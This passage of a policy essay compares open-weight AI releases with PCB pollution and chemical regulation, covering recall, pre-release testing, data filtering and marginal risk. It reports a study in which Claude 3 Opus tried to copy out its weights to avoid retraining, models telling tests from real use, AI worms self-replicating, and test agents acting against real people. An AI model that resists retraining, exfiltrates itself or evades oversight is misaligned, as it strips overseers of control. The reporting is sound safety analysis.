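Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. The devices required no password, and the researchers had instructed the models to spread. The lack of a password is a serious limitation, and Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. The instruction means the test cannot show whether a model would spread without being told to, but this matters less because anyone using a model as a worm would give it the same instruction.

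### Ability, inclination and cases outside tests

Air and colleagues separate a model's ability to replicate from its inclination to try, and they measured only ability. The evidence on inclination comes mostly from staged situations. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

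There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI model spreading its own weights across other people's computers outside a test. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes another AI worm from that year, but researchers had made that one too. The lack of a known case is limited evidence that none has occurred, since a well-hidden worm might go unreported for some time. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's challenge did affect people outside the test, but attacking someone's system is different from copying a model's weights onto it.

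### Two opposite inferences

Some people conclude from PCBs and computer worms that loss of control over AI is nothing new. Euronews (2026) notes that many computer viruses can already copy themselves. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a specialist in AI adoption, called Palisade's result "more a worm with a planner attached".

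People have lost control of things before through ordinary causes such as number, dispersal and durability. Copies of a model can become impossible to recall in the same way, however little agency the model has. But agency can still make the problem harder, just as an arsonist who watches where the fire engines go is a harder problem than a faulty wire. When administrators found a way to stop the Morris worm, it had no planner of the kind Casanova-Mazet describes.

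No chemical can look for a new host or react to a clean-up, and other people conclude from this that agency makes AI different in kind, so studying PCBs is of little help in understanding it. A model that did both, without anyone wanting it to, would be outside human control in a way that a downloaded file is not. But the difference is smaller than they suggest, because mosquitoes evolve and Conficker's creators adapted. Agency alone also doesn't make something impossible to recall. AISI's agents acted against real people, and staff still stopped them within an hour of noticing because the staff controlled the computers.

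People can supply the agency that both inferences assume must come from the model. Morris supplied the purpose for a program that had none, and Palisade's researchers did the same for Qwen3.6-27B with a single instruction. An open-weight model that can replicate when told to could therefore escape without wanting to. Anyone with a copy could give it the goal, and might then be no more able to recall it than Morris was to recall his program.

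## What should be decided before a model's weights are released

If a developer cannot recall a model, its last chance to prevent harm comes before anyone downloads the weights. Chemical regulators learned a similar lesson from substances such as PCBs. The United States and the European Union then wrote very different laws about what a company must show before it sells a chemical.

### Two chemical laws

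The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 banned PCBs, with some exceptions. But companies could keep selling about 62,000 other chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, without testing them. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it and hand over any safety data it had, but did not have to generate new data. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. If the EPA did nothing in those 90 days, the company could start making the chemical.

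The EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, and this was hard to show without tests. By 2005 the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five substances or groups of substances, including PCBs. Congress amended the law in 2016, and the EPA must now rule on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

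REACH, the EU law that took effect in 2007, put the burden of providing safety data on companies, under the heading "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply the data. Higher tonnages require more data. The law covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and by the last deadline for old chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

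European regulators therefore know much more about the chemicals in use than the EPA learned in its first 30 years under the 1976 act. But ECHA found missing data in most of the files it examined in 2018, and registering a substance does not mean anyone has judged it safe. REACH also exempts polymers such as PTFE from registration.

Even a careful review can miss a source of pollution. The EPA reviewed GenX in 2009 and ordered DuPont to capture or recycle 99% of what would otherwise escape. The order did not cover another process at the same plant that produced GenX as a by-product, and GenX reached the Cape Fear River.

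Rules for open-weight models have mostly been closer to the 1976 act than to REACH. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company could freely publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Testing for what others will do to the model

A chemist who tests one drum of a solvent can expect the next drum to be the same. People may modify a downloaded model within days, so its developer has to test what they could turn it into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

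Under the framework, developers attack their own model before release. They retrain it on harmful material and edit its weights to find the most dangerous thing they can get it to do. Ordinary tests, which only send the model questions and check its answers, can badly underestimate that danger.

The framework then applies a stricter limit than it would to a hosted model, because the developer will be unable to monitor users or block requests. Models in its green zone can be released in full, those in the yellow zone need a restricted or staged release, and those in the red zone are withheld. How strict the limit should be depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could gain, and how well society could cope. The framework leaves this to overall judgement and does not specify how much stricter the limit should be, so two developers could reach different decisions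 about the same model.

It also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. Palisade's replication experiment is some evidence that it does, since only the open-weight models could copy themselves.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that testers should say in advance what kind of attacker they are assuming, including the attacker's skill, money and time. Kimi K3 might look safe if testers assume a lone amateur, who could hardly afford to run it, but not if they assume a well-funded gang. Tse and colleagues add that amateurs don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because they can download a version that experts have already altered.

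Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore, in practice, ban the most capable open-weight models, whereas a rule like "no data, no market" would only require somebody to run the tests and report the results.

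### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying releasing weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

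Z.ai wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that its cyber abilities had developed faster than expected. The company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had intended. These are the scores Z.ai published:

| Model | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
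|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Fable 5, hosted | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hosted | 83.6% | 76.5% |

The delay gave the security partners a head start in finding flaws, and any flaw a software maker repaired in that time stayed repaired. Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The extra safeguards were less durable, since other people were offering versions of GLM-5.3 without them by early October.

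Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai is not a neutral judge of its own model. Z.ai also announced, before it had finished testing, how long the delay would last. The delay would have been a stronger safeguard if Z.ai had said in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the weights.

Developers can also restrict who gets the weights, but this fails if the files leak, as LLaMA's did. A safer option is to let approved researchers study the model on the developer's own computers. The developer can still switch the model off, although the researchers depend on the developer for access.

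### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Safeguards are easy to remove partly because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison usually still contains that information. Attempts to erase such information after training have not worked well. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse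 on unrelated tasks.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody included it in a question or gave them a search tool. They also had less than a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so it is hard to decide what to remove.

Filtering is probably much less useful against hacking, because finding and exploiting flaws draws on ordinary programming skill. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training on practical tasks. Filtering the base model's training text would therefore not have prevented the jump shown in the table.

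Another approach is to train a model in separate parts, so that the developer can leave out the dangerous part when it publishes the rest. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

### Marking weights so that people can trace copies

Developers can also build an identifying pattern into the weights, or train the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Investigators who find an altered copy could then tell which model it came from. Chemists similarly use the mix of compounds in a PCB sample to identify the commercial product it came from.

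If everybody downloads the same file, the mark identifies the model but not the person who misused it. A developer that releases weights only to approved users could mark each user's copy differently, which would help it find out who leaked the files. According to Tse and colleagues, people can remove current marks with some effort. Marks may still discourage careless misuse and help hosting sites recognise derivatives of a model they have banned, but they do not disable copies.

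### What the EU AI Act can order

The EU's AI Act provides for both withdrawal and recall of AI systems. In the European Commission's text, *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

Both definitions apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than to the models inside them. This year's amendments did not change the wording of either, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. But the European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it.

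If the same definition of recall applies to models, a developer might satisfy it without disabling a single copy, because a recall only has to aim at getting copies back or disabling them. The definition also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would not cover a hobbyist's copy of GLM-5.3.

These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes recall as the most extreme measure available and warns that the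 office responsible for enforcement is understaffed. The office prefers to start with technical discussions, so a recall order would probably come after many people had downloaded the model.

If the Commission ordered Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, the company could delete the files from its own pages, block Europeans from its hosted version and tell the customers it knew about to stop using the model. Most European companies would probably comply. But Z.ai could not switch off downloaded copies, and criminals would have no reason to delete theirs.

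Italy's attempt in early 2025 to block the Chinese company DeepSeek on privacy grounds had similar limits. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had it could keep using it. The weights also stayed freely available, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t building* (2026) points out.

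CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wants the EU to place legal duties on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub because model files pass through them. These duties would make a recall more effective, mainly against casual users. Canada had more success with PCBs by setting deadlines for the owners of contaminated equipment. A similar duty on companies that run AI models would reach many more copies than an order to the developer alone.

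### The case for open weights

Many technology companies think governments should not restrict open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 signatories on its first day. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, not including Anthropic.

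The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But people can benefit when nobody can recall a model. Whoever can switch off a dangerous model can also switch off a useful one, by mistake or to pressure its users. When the US government had Fable 5 suspended, European customers lost access without having any say. Such an order would not have affected a hospital running its own copy of GLM-5.3.

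The signatories also argue that relying on a few hosted models is itself dangerous, because if thousands of companies depend on the same service, one break-in or hidden fault could affect them all at once. Open weights spread this risk. They also spread power by letting a small country or company adapt a strong model without permission from a large American company. Competition from free models also keeps prices down.

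According to the letter, defenders need models as good as the attackers', and more outside testers will find more faults. Tse and colleagues also cite benefits for research, privacy and neglected languages.

Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on free models, so they have a financial interest in open weights. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and has the opposite interest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes banning open-weight models and agrees that they widen access and give customers more control. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, and doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population would take years.

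The letter is weakest where it asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when people can fix the problem afterwards, as with a browser flaw. But by the time a chemist found PCBs in wildlife, nobody could recover them. Likewise, if a released model were shown to be capable of helping start an epidemic, it would be too late to recall the model.

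### Does only additional harm count?

Supporters of open weights often argue that regulators should consider only marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a criminal can find instructions in a library, they argue, withholding a model that repeats them protects nobody and denies everyone else a useful tool.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading hosted models on a test of practical biological knowledge. But other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so the release added much less than the score alone suggests.

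How much a release adds to existing capabilities depends on which tools it is compared with. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on exploiting flaws, well below the 78.0% scored by Fable 5, a hosted model, so it added nothing to what hosted models could already do. It scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, the better of the two earlier open-weight models in the table. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more relevant to misuse, because criminals can strip its safeguards but not those of a hosted model.

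Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch. The results of a joint US and UK test of Kimi K3 in July were more reassuring. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the best hosted models did so in about 20 on average with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 is much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws, so the test is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

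The history of chemical pollution suggests a problem with judging each model release separately. Every factory that discharged PCBs into a river could truthfully say that it added only a little to what was already there. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than half a percentage point above the current level. Twenty such models could together raise it by 10 points, and the regulator would approve them all because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

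Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that abilities do not accumulate the way PCBs do. If nine freely available models can already find a particular software flaw, a tenth that finds the same flaw adds almost no risk. People can also fix software between releases, so the risk from earlier models may fall.

The reply is correct for models that duplicate existing abilities, but not for a series in which each model can do slightly more than the last. Regulators could deal with both cases by comparing each model with today's tools and with those available on a fixed earlier date. In the example, a limit of 2 points above the original level would stop the series after four releases.

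### Should being impossible to recall trigger stricter review?

The fact that a model cannot be recalled does not by itself justify a strict review. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, and most are too weak to help anyone do serious damage. Reviewing all of them would be expensive and would prevent little harm. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly recommends that rules focus on a model's capabilities and risks rather than on openness alone.

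If a model has dangerous abilities, though, the fact that it cannot be recalled is a good reason to set a stricter standard for release, because nobody can correct a mistaken approval by switching the model off. Delaying release is useful only if somebody uses the time to test the model.

The review should be short, because the best open-weight models were only about 4 to 7 months behind hosted ones on AISI's cyber tests. A review that took half a year could make a model outdated before anyone could download it. Reviews would also work much better with international agreement. Amodei thinks China would have to take part, since a file published in one country is available everywhere.

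The case for a stricter standard could become stronger or weaker as evidence comes in:

| Question | Supports a stricter standard | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can misuse the model? | Altered open-weight models give attackers help they cannot get from hosted ones | Attackers get past the safeguards on hosted models just as easily |
| Do safeguards last? | People keep removing them cheaply | Training-data filtering works at full scale and against the abilities that matter |
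| Who gains more from release? | Attackers exploit flaws before defenders repair them | Repairs reach users first, release after release |
| Do tests predict harm? | Altered copies turn out to be more dangerous than the tests indicated | Years of releases bring no serious surprises |

On the second question, the evidence so far supports a stricter standard, especially for cyber abilities. The evidence on other abilities is much thinner. In August 2026, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that criminals or spies use such tools, but not that a hosted model would have refused to help them. Investigators could help settle the question by recording, in each serious case, which model the attackers used and whether a hosted model would have blocked the same requests.
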